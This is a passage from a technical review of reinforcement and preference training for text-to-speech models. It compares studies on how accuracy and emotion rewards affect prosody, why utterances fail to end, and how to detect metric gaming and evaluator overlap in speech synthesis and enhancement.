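Suppose the recogniser correctly transcribes both a plain and an anxious reading of the train sentence. It gives each of the ten words a probability of 98% in the plain reading and 90% in the anxious one. U_c is 1 for both, but the reward is 0.97 for the plain reading and 0.86 for the anxious one. GRPO would reinforce the plain reading, although both contain every word.

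Such ties are common, since Liu and colleagues found that U_c was usually 1 across about 8,000 generated readings, while U_n still varied. Rewarding the recogniser's confidence does not necessarily make speech less expressive, because the recogniser may be unsure about a slurred consonant that listeners would also dislike. The effect depends on how often the model's clearest readings are also its least expressive.

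### The Korean call-centre study

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, report the largest flattening. They started from Llasa-1B, an open TTS model that predicts speech tokens, and continued its training on 36,000 hours of Korean. They then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer-service conversations, and applied GRPO with 1.6 million text prompts. Their reward had the same form and the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights as Liu and colleagues'. They tuned the two constants (both 3 in the formulas above) but don't report the values.

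The test used 50 utterances from real calls. Twenty-seven listeners cast 596 votes, each time choosing which of two anonymous samples had more natural pitch and prosodic flow, or declaring a tie. The team converted the votes into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Model | CER (%) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 2.90 | 1150 |
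| GRPO, CER and NLL | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

GRPO produced the lowest CER and the lowest rating. The ratings imply that listeners would prefer the fine-tuned model to the GRPO version about nine times in ten. Commercial systems from ElevenLabs (955), Supertone (1047) and OpenAI (849) also rated above the GRPO version.

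The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the loss of preference. If the 50 utterances average 30 characters, a fall in the error rate from 2.90% to 2.20% means about ten fewer character errors across the test.

Shin and colleagues attribute the low rating to monotone delivery. They plot the distribution of pitch before and after GRPO and describe a loss of variation, but do not quantify it. Because the listeners were judging pitch and phrasing, their votes support this explanation better than a general naturalness rating would.

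It is less clear which part of the reward caused the flattening. The paper defines its likelihood term as an average "per generated token" and describes it as rewarding acoustic likelihood, but the conclusion calls it "Whisper-NLL", after the speech recogniser. If the term measures the recogniser's confidence in the script, plain speech may score higher because it is easier to transcribe. If it instead measures how predictable the speech tokens are, it directly rewards predictable delivery, and the recogniser is not the main cause.

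### Why similar training can leave the voice intact

Liu and colleagues obtained a different result with almost the same reward. They trained CosyVoice 2 on 4,000 sentences in four languages and asked ten native speakers of each language to rate the naturalness of 30 samples per system. Ratings rose significantly in all four languages, including Korean. In English they rose from 4.22 to 4.43 on a five-point scale.

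They also trained on each part of the reward separately. NLL alone gave more natural speech than CER alone in every language except Korean, where the difference was not significant. This is the opposite of what one would expect if rewarding a recogniser's confidence always flattened speech.

Their other model was Llasa-1B, the starting point for the Korean system. GRPO cut its Chinese CER from 7.73% to 1.30% but did not significantly improve its naturalness. Correcting that many errors should have made the speech sound better, so a loss of expression may have cancelled some of the benefit, but this is only a guess because the paper doesn't give the naturalness ratings.

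The amount of training could explain much of the difference between the studies. Shin and colleagues used 400 times as many prompts as Liu and colleagues, which gave the policy far more opportunity to drift towards whatever earned a high reward. Liu and colleagues used a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.1) than the role-play system that lost its expression (β = 0.001). Shin and colleagues don't report theirs. The starting models also differ, and a voice fine-tuned on lively conversation has more expression to lose than a general-purpose one.

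The loss of expression may also depend on the language. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so a completely monotone reading would also make some words hard to tell apart. *SwanVoice* (2026), which describes an expressive system for long monologues and dialogues, uses a reward that checks tones as well as speech sounds. Standard Korean has no such tones, so a recogniser does less to preserve pitch in Korean. However, the role-play system was also Mandarin, so tones can't protect all of a speaker's expression.

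Several papers from 2026 report better accuracy without a loss of predicted quality. In *GROW*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewarded word accuracy and speaker similarity in a model that generates speech without discrete tokens. The average WER on three test sets fell from 2.02% to 1.56%, while the UTMOS quality score stayed at its original level. *Noise-Aware Lombard Speech Synthesis via Flow-GRPO for Intelligibility Optimization* (2026) describes a system designed to produce speech that is intelligible in noise. On English, it had a lower WER than F5-TTS (1.50% against 1.62%) and a higher UTMOS score (3.85 against 3.68).

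These results are evidence that rewards for accuracy do not inevitably make speech worse. They are weaker evidence about expression, because a quality predictor can give a high score to a clear but monotonous voice.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) combined rewards for word accuracy, speaker similarity and predicted quality in *FlowTTS-GRPO*. Listeners preferred the trained versions of CosyVoice 3 and F5-TTS for voice similarity and perceptual quality. But in CosyVoice 3 they trained only the flow-matching stage and left the language model, which plans most of the delivery, unchanged. This limits how much the reward could flatten the delivery.

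### Utterances that never end

Shin and colleagues tried to counter the monotone by adding speaker similarity to the reward, with weights of 0.5 for CER, 0.3 for NLL and 0.2 for similarity. Similarity rose, but CER jumped to 42.63%. The model still spoke the text, but it often failed to produce the end-of-sequence token that stops generation.

A CER can be this high even when every intended word is audible, because anything the model says after the script counts as insertions. In a test of 50 equally long scripts, the average CER would rise by 40 percentage points if the model read 20 of them twice. It would rise by the same amount if the model finished two of the scripts and then kept talking for ten times their length. Shin and colleagues don't separate insertions from other errors or count the runaway utterances, so either pattern could account for most of the increase.

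Listeners still rated this version 125 points above the one trained without speaker similarity. They were judging pitch and flow, and a livelier voice may have outweighed the unwanted ending.

The reward should have discouraged these failures. With Liu and colleagues' constant of 3 in U_c, a reading with a CER of 100% could receive a reward of at most about 0.01, even with perfect scores on the other terms. A smaller constant would penalise such a reading less, and the paper doesn't give the value used.

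Shin and colleagues suggest that the model had partly "hacked" the objective, but unstable training fits the evidence at least as well. A policy that hacks a reward should earn more of it, and they report only that similarity went up, not whether the total reward did.

The way GRPO handles length may be one cause of runaway readings. Its usual formula averages over the tokens in each reading, so each token in a 1,500-token runaway has a twentieth of the weight of a token in a normal 75-token reading. The point at which the model should have stopped therefore receives very little of the penalty.

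Gao and colleagues saw similar failures in CosyVoice 2, where some sampled readings repeated many tokens and never reached a stop token. When they combined GRPO with DiffRO, these readings also damaged the DiffRO updates. Applying DiffRO only to readings with above-average rewards lowered WER from 3.78% to 3.38% in Chinese and from 6.24% to 5.40% in English.

In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter in a commercial system. They exclude readings from GRPO updates if they have extreme repetition or no stop token, and add a reward that discourages unusual lengths. Excluding failed readings keeps them from disrupting updates but also removes a chance to penalise the failures.

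Rewarding speaker similarity isn't always destabilising. In *GROW*, similarity rose from 0.676 to 0.715 while WER fell. Yang and colleagues standardised the similarity and accuracy scores separately within each group before adding them, so neither could dominate merely because it varied more. They also penalised departures from the original model. Wang and colleagues likewise scaled each reward by its spread, after finding that training on a single reward often harmed other qualities. Shin and colleagues combined the raw scores first and didn't test whether scaling them separately would have prevented the runaway speech.

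### Three rounds of human preferences

Shin and colleagues concluded that prosody needs human judgement because no reliable automatic reward exists for it. They therefore used DPO with human preferences between pairs of readings. In each of three rounds, the current model produced new readings, people labelled 200 pairs, and the model trained on those pairs alone, with the previous round's model as the reference.

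The paper says that the rating "rises to 1096.5" after the first round, but this is a fall from the fine-tuned model's starting rating of 1150.1. The rating reached 1190.1 after round two and fell to 1064.2 after round three, so only round two beat the starting model. All three rounds had a higher CER than the starting model's 2.90%.

Even the gain in round two is uncertain. A 40-point lead means listeners would prefer the new version about 56% of the time. The 596 votes covered nine systems, or about 130 comparisons per system. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a difference between two similar systems is therefore also about 40 points. Shin and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also chose round two as the best using the same votes they report for it, which tends to exaggerate its lead.

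They suggest that later pairs taught the model less because its readings had become more alike. This could explain why progress stopped, but not why the rating dropped by 126 points. Accumulated drift may also have played a part. The reference model was updated after each round, so training restrained how far the model moved in each round but not its total distance from the original model.

DPO started from the fine-tuned model, before GRPO had made it monotone. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training the same model, and does not test whether DPO can restore lost expression. Shin and colleagues say that pitch variation was greater after DPO than after GRPO, but the plot they cite is labelled as a comparison of speech before and after GRPO.

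Even so, the worst DPO round rated 310 points above GRPO, a gap much larger than chance would explain. Training on 600 human-labelled pairs avoided most of the damage that GRPO caused with this reward. It remains unclear whether this training improves on ordinary fine-tuning. The human labels may also not be the only reason it avoided the damage, since GRPO trained on far more prompts.

### Rewarding pitch and emphasis

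Some aspects of prosody can be rewarded automatically. Gao and colleagues rewarded CosyVoice 2 for greater variation in pitch within a reading and for differences between the token sequences in a group. Adding these terms raised WER slightly, from 3.33% to 3.41% in Chinese and from 5.28% to 5.58% in English. Gao and colleagues say this version did best in a subjective evaluation but give no scores.

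A reward for more variation has no obvious upper limit, and a model could earn it by letting its pitch wobble. Xie and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the model for matching the variation in a reference recording. But the right amount of variation can still be in the wrong place. If the speaker stresses "nine" in our sentence to correct someone who expected the train at ten, a model that stresses "to" instead could have exactly the same pitch spread. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026) notes that its own pitch and tempo measures don't cover emphasis or whether the stress suits the context. Such statistics are more useful for detecting monotone speech than for defining good delivery.

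Xiang and colleagues reward plausible pause timing and diversity alongside word accuracy. In the first phase of reward training, they also leave out examples with style instructions, because the basic reward doesn't measure whether the model followed them. Their system ranked first on the Artificial Analysis speech leaderboard on July 16, 2026, although its confidence interval overlapped with that of the next system. Training with a word-accuracy reward can evidently still produce a strong commercial voice, but the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the additional rewards.

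Li, Silas and colleagues (2026), in *EmphTTS*, reward emphasis on particular words and present this as a way to avoid the collapse in the Korean study. Their reward is speaker similarity plus balanced accuracy for emphasis, minus three times the WER. Balanced accuracy is the average of two proportions, the share of words that should be emphasised and were, and the share of other words that were left unstressed. A completely flat reading of a ten-word sentence with one word to emphasise would be right about nine words but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

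The training changes only a component that chooses the total length of the utterance, in steps of a tenth of a second. The model that turns the text into speech stays frozen. A longer utterance can leave time to stress a word, but the reward can't directly train the model to vary its pitch.

| System | Emphasis F1 | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, without a duration predictor | 0.70 | 3.31 |
| SFT, slowed by about 10% | 0.71 | 3.22 |
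| SFT, with a duration predictor | 0.67 | 4.52 |
| EmphTTS | 0.75 | 3.25 |

F1 combines the share of intended emphases that the system produced with the share of produced emphases that were intended. Li and colleagues measured it with a different emphasis detector from the one used in the reward. Listeners preferred the emphasis in EmphTTS to that in the SFT version with a duration predictor by 43.7% to 30.0%. The difference between EmphTTS and the simpler SFT version without a duration predictor, 35.5% to 32.5%, was not significant.

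EmphTTS places emphasis more accurately, but the paper reports no measure of pitch variation, so it doesn't show that pitch recovered. Its starting model also hadn't suffered a collapse. The comparison lacks a version trained with GRPO but without the emphasis reward, so some of the improvement may have come from the other two rewards, which could have helped the duration predictor choose lengths that suited the frozen speech model.

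## Training for emotion while keeping the words

Many developers reward both style and word accuracy, because rewarding only style can make the model lose words, and rewarding only accuracy can make its delivery flat. The formula that combines the two scores determines how much improvement in style makes up for one lost word, even if nobody chose that trade-off deliberately.

### Sums, harmonic means and gates

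Suppose a furious reading of the train sentence scores 0.95 for style and 0.30 for words, while a milder one scores 0.60 for both. The furious reading has the higher ordinary average, 0.625 to 0.600, but the lower harmonic mean, 0.456 to 0.600.

In the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in style always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in words. In the harmonic mean of a style score S and a word score W, a small gain in words raises the result (S/W)² times as much as an equal gain in style, or about ten times as much for the furious reading. However, the harmonic mean protects the weaker score, which may not be the word score. If a reading scores 1.00 for words and 0.60 for style, a gain of only 0.043 in style makes up for a fall in the word score from 1.00 to 0.90.

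A harmonic mean also can't correct a faulty score or make up for a missing one. Han and colleagues used a harmonic mean for a voice aimed at older people, and the voice filled its speech with pauses because the style score favoured them. Shin and colleagues used a harmonic mean for their Korean voice, which became flat because neither score measured expression.

*TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system with a three-part reward, in which the word score is exp(−k · WER), where WER is the word error rate. With k = 3, raising the error rate from 0% to 10% lowers the score by 0.26, but raising it from 100% to 110% lowers the score by only about 0.01. The score therefore separates good readings from slightly flawed ones, but barely distinguishes bad readings from terrible ones.

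For their role-play system, Ren and colleagues combined a sum with a gate, a limit beyond which a reading earns nothing:

R = 15 + MCLP − 10 · CER, if CER is at most 0.2

R = 0, if CER is above 0.2.

Each percentage point of CER lowers the reward by 0.1, which is more than the average gain in style from training with this reward. The style score, MCLP, rose by 0.089 with the earlier dialogue as input and by 0.044 without it. Based on the test averages with earlier dialogue, about 70% of the increase in reward came from better word accuracy.

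The penalty is even harsher for a single short line. In a line of 11 characters, one wrong character carries a penalty of 0.91, and a third error triggers the gate. If the recogniser mistranscribes one character of an emotional but correct reading, that reading will probably score lower than a plainer one.

When every reading passes the gate, the constant 15 has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. It only increases the penalty for failing. If seven of eight readings score about 10.2 and the eighth scores zero, the group's standard deviation is about 3.4, so a style difference of 0.05 between two of the passing readings changes their advantages by only 0.015. In a group with no failures and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same difference would change their advantages by 1.

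Ren and colleagues describe the effect as a curriculum in which the model must become intelligible before it can earn reward for style. This works only if the starting model is already fairly intelligible, because if all eight readings fail, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The full reward improved both word accuracy and listeners' ratings of style. This result is the best direct evidence that a combined reward can prevent the collapse seen when only style is rewarded. The style rating was 3.58, still well below the 4.46 for the actors' recordings. Ren and colleagues didn't test the CER penalty without the gate, so the penalty alone may have been enough to prevent the collapse.

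Xie and colleagues gave words a similar priority in their voice-imitation system. They rescaled each reward so that the best of the four readings scored 1 and the worst 0, then applied weights of 1.5 for words, 1 for speaker similarity and 0.2 each for pitch and loudness. Words therefore counted for slightly more than the other three rewards combined. When 24 listeners rated how well the speech matched the recording's style, the average rose from 3.07 to 3.27, and naturalness barely changed.

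### Three systems that reward emotion

In *RLAIF-SPA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a plain weighted sum that favours style, with a reward of 0.7 times a style score minus 0.3 times the WER. For the style score, a language model reads the text and proposes labels for structure, emotion, speed and tone, and an audio model then checks which of the four fit the generated speech. If the four labels share the style weight equally, each additional match adds 0.175 to the reward, enough to offset a rise of 58 percentage points in the WER.

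Such generous terms might be expected to damage the words, but the WER (in per cent) did not rise on any of the three test sets:

| Training | Read English | Sitcom dialogue | Emotional Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 8.89 | 17.32 | 3.75 |
| Word reward only | 8.08 | 18.90 | 3.83 |
| Word and style rewards | 5.80 | 8.92 | 3.68 |

Yang and colleagues credit the WER penalty for this stability. But the penalty did little by itself, and most of the improvement appeared only when they added the style reward. They didn't train a version without the penalty, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it caused the stability. The lopsided weights may have been less dangerous than they look, because labels either match or don't, and when every reading in a group matches the same labels, only the WER separates them.

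The evidence that emotion improved is mixed. On read English, listeners' ratings of emotion rose from 5.33 to 6.53, with margins of error of about 0.5. The gains on the other two test sets were too small to rule out chance. An emotion recogniser not used in the reward found the intended emotion in 30% of the read English samples, up from 23%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five emotions.

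*EMORL-TTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds together rewards for emotion, intensity and emphasis, but has no reward for getting the words right. A reading earns 5 points if an emotion recogniser picks the requested emotion and loses 1 if it doesn't. Making the emotion more obvious earns no extra points from this reward, which removes one incentive to exaggerate. The intensity reward is highest in the middle of the requested range, so exaggerating can lower it.

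After reward training, the recogniser's accuracy at identifying emotion in the generated speech rose from 81% to 88%. The same family of recogniser supplied the reward, but the accuracy of 30 human listeners also rose, from 76% to 89%, so the improvement was probably real. The listeners' ratings of naturalness and overall quality barely changed, from 4.92 to 4.94.

A collapse like the one in the role-play study would surely have lowered those ratings. A smaller loss of word accuracy could have gone unnoticed, because Li and colleagues report no WER for EMORL-TTS. The system's apparent stability may be partly due to its KL penalty, which had a β of 0.1, a hundred times that of the role-play system. Its published formula also clips changes relative to the SFT model, whereas GRPO usually clips them relative to the latest version of the policy. If the code follows the formula, this would limit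 the total change as well as the change at each step.

*GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) describes a system trained with rewards for word accuracy, speaker similarity, emotion and laughter. Training normalises each reward separately, as in *GROW*, then normalises their weighted sum. The report credits this reward training with better pronunciation, voice similarity and naturalness, and more expressive emotion.

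GLM-TTS also lets GRPO raise a token's probability by more in one update than it can lower it. Under the usual 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A looser upper limit helps rare, lively deliveries become common faster, but it would do the same for rare, garbled ones if they earned a high reward.

### Requiring several judges to agree

A developer can also avoid deciding how to weigh the scores against each other by using only comparisons in which one output is better on every score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, for models that clean up damaged recordings. They kept a DPO pair only if the winner scored higher on predicted listening quality, signal quality, content preservation and similarity to the speaker's voice.

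The table compares this rule with pairs chosen by a single score, for a model that predicts speech tokens one after another:

| Pairs chosen by | Listening quality | Signal quality | Content | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.556 | 3.294 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| Listening quality | 4.810 | 3.300 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
| Signal quality | 4.600 | 3.317 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
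| Content | 4.612 | 3.291 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| Speaker similarity | 4.577 | 3.285 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| All four | 4.850 | 3.331 | 0.803 | 0.904 |

Training on unanimous pairs improved all four scores and gave the best result on three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement between judges reduces reward hacking, but there was little to reduce, since the worst declines under single-score training were about 0.01 for signal quality and 0.003 for content. The judges that chose the pairs also scored the test. Human listeners preferred the trained version of this model to the original in 54.5% of comparisons and the original in 24.2%, but they did not compare training on unanimous pairs with training on single-score pairs.

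The judges agree on fewer pairs as their number grows. If four judges ranked readings independently, they would agree on only one pair in eight. The rule could also hold back emotional speech. If a recogniser often makes a mistake or two on furious readings, a furious reading will rarely beat a calm one on both word accuracy and emotion, so few pairs will teach the model to sound furious.

### Separate tokens for words and style

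Nie and colleagues built HPRO's reward model with two networks, one for content and one for style, to reduce what they call information conflict. Each network takes the policy's speech tokens and rounds its output to a limited set of codes, 1,296 for content and 64 for style. This information bottleneck is meant to make each network keep only the information needed for its own task.

The content network learns to support transcription, while the style network learns to predict the emotion of the sentence and how it changes from word to word. A third network rebuilds the original speech tokens from both outputs. The content network could make rebuilding easier by storing pitch and timing along with the words. Nie and colleagues prevent this by stopping the gradient, so that rebuilding errors never update the content network.

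They do update the style network, which could make the task easier by storing the sounds of words. Only its other tasks and its bottleneck, which is fairly wide, discourage this. If the network produces one code for each of CosyVoice 2's 25 tokens per second, 64 possible codes can carry up to 150 bits per second. The train sentence has 41 letters and lasts about three seconds, so spelling it out takes at most about 64 bits per second. The style codes could therefore hold the words, and Nie and colleagues don't report testing whether they do.

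The separation also exists only inside the reward model. The policy still produces a single stream of speech tokens, and changing one token can affect both networks. The separation may make a word reward more precise, but it doesn't replace one, since the WER more than tripled without the content objectives.

HPRO adds its objectives in three stages. In the first stage, the policy learns to match the content and style codes of a real recording at every position, under a KL penalty. The second stage adds a transcription objective and a word-by-word emotion objective, and the third adds the emotion of the whole sentence. The Gumbel-Softmax temperature falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0.8, which makes the token choices sharper. Nie and colleagues intend this order to prevent early reward hacking, since the policy learns the basic structure of the speech before it can optimise a single emotion score.

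| Training | WER (%) | Word-level emotion match | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.42 | 0.297 | 0.641 |
| + frame objectives | 4.85 | 0.332 | 0.650 |
| + word objectives | 3.99 | 0.350 | 0.653 |
| + sentence objective | 4.02 | 0.339 | 0.672 |

Nearly all of the improvement in word accuracy came before the sentence-level emotion objective was added. This objective raised emotion similarity but slightly weakened the word-by-word match, perhaps because a single label for the whole sentence evens out changes within it. The first stage also needs a real recording of every training sentence, so HPRO loses one of the main advantages of reward training, which is that it can work without such recordings.

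Listeners' ratings of how well the emotion suited the meaning averaged 3.65 for HPRO, 3.53 for CosyVoice 2 and 3.69 for IndexTTS2, another emotional TTS system. The standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.4, so these differences are weak evidence that the systems differ in this respect. HPRO's advantage over IndexTTS2 in WER is much larger, at 4.02% against 6.74%.

HPRO had a smaller lead over an imitation of DiffRO, which Nie and colleagues made by removing HPRO's frame objectives and word-by-word emotion objective, leaving the transcription and sentence-level emotion objectives. This version had a WER of 4.35% and an emotion similarity of 0.662, both clearly better than SFT. HPRO improved on it by only a third of a percentage point in WER and 0.01 in similarity.

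The comparison also doesn't test whether separating words from style helps. Nie and colleagues built their imitation of DiffRO within the HPRO framework, so it apparently used the same two networks. Testing a version with the same objectives but a single network would show how much the separation contributes.

### Feedback at the point of error

GRPO's single advantage for a whole reading can't single out a garbled word, so *M5-TTS* adds feedback for individual characters. It aligns the recogniser's transcript with the script and counts the errors at each character in every reading of the group. The local advantage of reading i at character j is

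a_ij = (μ_j − e_ij) / σ_j,

where e_ij is the number of errors, and μ_j and σ_j are the group's mean and standard deviation at that character.

If one reading out of four gets a character wrong, its local advantage at that character is −1.73, and the other three readings get 0.58. An error may begin before it is audible, so the method also passes negative values back to earlier characters in the same clause. The previous character receives 37% of the value and the one before it 14%. The method then uses the timing of the characters to assign these values to frames of speech. It multiplies them by 0.5 and adds them to the advantage for the whole reading, which comes from speaker similarity and pauses.

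M5-TTS has no emotion reward, but the same calculation could apply to the snarled reading of the train sentence, which had an advantage of 1.63 for its emotion. Suppose the recogniser gets all five letters of "coast" wrong, and only in that reading. After weighting, the local penalty runs from −1.36 at the "c" to −0.87 at the "t". Adding the emotion advantage still gives a positive total for every letter, so training would reinforce the snarl. Doubling the weight of the local feedback would make every total negative. Locating the error helps, but the developer still has to choose how much weight to give correct words relative to emotion.

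Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of an error. The method assigns any extra speech at the end to the last character. If the other three readings stop correctly, a reading with one extra character gets the same local advantage as a reading with a hundred.

After GRPO, the system's error rate fell from 1.70% to 1.37% on a Chinese test set, from 3.60% to 2.91% on an English one, and from 20.92% to 17.48% on difficult Chinese texts, with no loss of speaker similarity. According to the paper, these results don't isolate the effect of the local feedback. The paper also reports voice breaks and hoarse or muted passages in highly expressive speech, which a count of character errors may miss.

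Kotoge and Sasaki (2026), in *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, target individual tokens in preference training. Their method, TKTO, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each reading, so it can use readings that have no matching opposite. Kotoge and Sasaki define a reward for each token,

r_t = log(π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)),

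and compare it with a baseline, the KL divergence between the two models at that position. Training raises r_t above the baseline in desirable readings and lowers it in undesirable ones, with more weight on the tokens that matter most.

The method finds those tokens without human labels for them. In Japanese, where one written character can have several pronunciations, Kotoge and Sasaki report a 39% improvement in accuracy and a 54% reduction in CER. The targeted tokens received 12.8 times as strong a reward. But this test measured pronunciation. A mispronunciation occurs at a specific point in a sentence, while anger may be spread across the whole sentence, so targeting a few tokens may be less effective for emotion.

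### What the KL penalty protects

Most of these systems also use a KL penalty. When garbled readings score higher than clear ones, the penalty can limit their spread but not prevent it. It works better when garbled readings score no higher, because it then helps keep them as rare as they are in the reference model, even though the reward does not depend on the words.

The protection also depends on which model serves as the reference. EMORL-TTS and M5-TTS use a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. The formula in RLAIF-SPA instead measures distance from the previous version of the policy, which changes during training.

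Suppose that 1% of readings are garbled and each update raises the odds of a garbled reading by 10%. Each update moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most about 0.001 from the previous version. After 50 updates, 54% of readings are garbled, and the divergence from the original model is about 1.8. A penalty based on the previous version would stay small at every update, while one based on the original would grow throughout.

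### Training only part of the system

Freezing part of a system gives firmer protection, because the reward can't change what that part has learned. In *DMOSpeech 2*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO only to the component that chooses an utterance's total length. For each text, they sampled 16 lengths, generated speech at each, and rewarded word recognition and speaker similarity. The generator that turns text into a spectrogram stayed fixed during this stage.

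The word error rate in English fell from 3.75% to 1.75%, and the character error rate in Chinese fell from 2.00% to 1.53%. Speaker similarity also improved, and listeners found the speech more natural in both languages. A policy that controls only length can't learn to add clicks or replace a word with a snarl, but it could still choose lengths that make the speech too slow or too fast.

The number of trainable parameters matters less than what they control. Xie and colleagues trained only four short vectors, but these influenced the whole spectrogram, and training with rewards that didn't account for the words still more than doubled the WER. Training parameters that control only length is safer but, as with EmphTTS, the reward then can't directly make the generator's delivery more emotional.

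Freezing a component also preserves its faults. The generator in DMOSpeech 2 is a student model that imitates a slower teacher, using 4 steps instead of 32. Across repeated readings of the same text, the student's pitch varied 30% less than the teacher's, and training the length component did not change this. Li and colleagues attribute the reduced variation to imitating the teacher. The student had also trained directly on word recognition and speaker similarity, so those objectives may have contributed.

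Their remedy is to run the teacher for the first 14 steps, which largely settle the timing and pitch, and the student for the last two. This recovered most of the lost variety, with an English WER of 1.74%. Chinese listeners found the result more natural than speech from the student alone, while English listeners heard almost no difference.

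## How to detect reward hacking in speech

Gates, KL penalties and frozen components make reward hacking less likely, but a developer still has to check whether it has happened. The training score can't show this, because it rises both when the speech improves and when the scoring model overrates it more.

### High scores, bad sound

The clearest demonstration comes from speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings. Researchers often use Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ), a 2001 formula that predicts how listeners would rate a processed recording by comparing it with the clean original. In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a network only to maximise PESQ. It scored 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art, compared with 1.97 for the untreated noisy recordings and 2.78 for the same network trained to match the clean waveform.

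Ten audio experts rated the PESQ-trained network worst, below even the noisy recordings, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts. It scored 1.46 on POLQA, the standard that replaced PESQ, while the noisy recordings scored 3.11. The word error rate was 8.5%, close to the 8.3% before enhancement, so checking the words alone would have missed the damage.

The team also trained a network to raise PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible, and it learned to start each file with a loud click. They then reproduced the trick by hand, setting the first of the thousands of numbers in each noisy recording to 666 and leaving the rest unchanged. Average PESQ rose to 3.46, fourth on a public leaderboard at the time. PESQ begins by matching the loudness of the two recordings, and one enormous value disrupts this step enough that the formula underestimates the noise. A later step multiplies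 the first number by zero, so the click itself does not lower the score. A small change to the loudness calculation closed this loophole, but the first network had exploited a different one.

These networks were deliberately extreme. Developers usually add PESQ as a minor term beside other goals, and *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested this milder use. It compared three versions of one enhancement system, trained with no, medium and high weight on PESQ. On recordings like those in training, the PESQ score rose with the weight, from 2.91 to 3.56 to 3.73. Twelve audio experts, comparing pairs blind, ranked the versions in the opposite order. Their choices imply that listeners would prefer the version trained without PESQ to the medium-weight version about 59% of the time and to the high-weight version about 85% of the time.

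The same study found that scores reported as separate measures can largely duplicate one another. Enhancement papers often report PESQ beside three composite scores, for speech distortion, background noise and overall quality. All three are calculated partly from PESQ, which accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance. If all four scores rise, the cause may be little more than an improvement in PESQ.

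### Evaluators that share a teacher

In emotional TTS, this kind of overlap is harder to spot because it can pass through the labels. Gao and colleagues, for example, tested DiffRO with emotion2vec-plus-large, which had also labelled the reward model's training data. Suppose emotion2vec tends to label breathy speech as sad. The reward model learns this from the labels, the policy adds breath to earn the reward, and emotion2vec labels the result as sad in the test. Nobody trained the policy on emotion2vec directly, but measured accuracy rises even if listeners hear no extra sadness.

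Nie and colleagues say their evaluation of HPRO avoids circularity because training uses tokens inside their reward model, while the tests use external models on finished audio. This gives some protection, because a token sequence that exploits a quirk only the reward model has shouldn't raise a score that another model computes from the audio.

But HPRO's reward model also learned to match the probability that emotion2vec-plus-large gave each emotion, and it learned word-by-word emotion from a second recogniser. The paper doesn't name the models behind its two emotion measures. If they are the same two recognisers, the test would count any mistake the reward model copied from them as a success. Separating tokens from audio doesn't remove that problem, so the claim to avoid circularity is too strong.

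The word test also overlaps with the reward model, though less. The part of the reward model that checks the words started from the decoder of Whisper-medium, and the WER is computed with Whisper-large-v3. These models are from the same family, so they probably share some errors. HPRO's listening test has no such overlap, but HPRO's advantage in that test was small.

The same scoring models can select the training samples, supply the reward and produce the evaluation figures. Schuhmann (2026), in *Directing a speech model*, acknowledges this overlap in an open voice-acting system from the research group LAION. One combined score, used to choose the best performance, correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with its own word-accuracy component and at almost zero with its genuineness component. The peak-emotion term had reached its maximum in 92% of performances, so it could not distinguish between those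 performances.

A developer can find much of the overlap between training and evaluation by listing every model that selected or labelled data, supplied a reward or chose the final version, and noting which models learned from which. An evaluator isn't held out if it appears on the list or taught one of the models on it.

### Transcribe with a held-out recogniser

An evaluation should check the words with a speech recogniser from a different family than the one used in the reward. It should report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately, because deletions suggest lost words and insertions suggest repetition or speech that doesn't stop. The role-play and Korean call-centre studies did not include this breakdown.

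Strong speech recognisers can hide damage by filling in words from context. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings and gave the same recordings to seven recognisers. On noisy speech, the people got 85.6% of the words right. Whisper Large v3 Turbo got 94.1%, while QuartzNet, a small recogniser that makes little use of context, got 58.2%. Whisper may correctly transcribe a mumbled "coast" in "The last train to the coast" even though many listeners would miss it.

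QuartzNet's accuracy depends more on the sound itself but matches human accuracy less closely. Across the seven listening conditions, average accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.97 to 0.99 for the Whisper models and at 0.74 for QuartzNet. It therefore makes sense to use a simple recogniser like QuartzNet alongside one like Whisper. If errors rise with the simple recogniser but not with Whisper, the words have probably become less distinct but are still guessable. These recordings contained noise and enhancement artefacts, so the exact figures won't apply to TTS.

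Whisper can also produce text that nobody spoke, and sometimes repeats a phrase many times. In the larger set of recordings that de Oliveira and colleagues tested, such a loop raised one recording's WER to 2,161%. In a test of 500 utterances, one such recording would raise the average WER by more than four percentage points.

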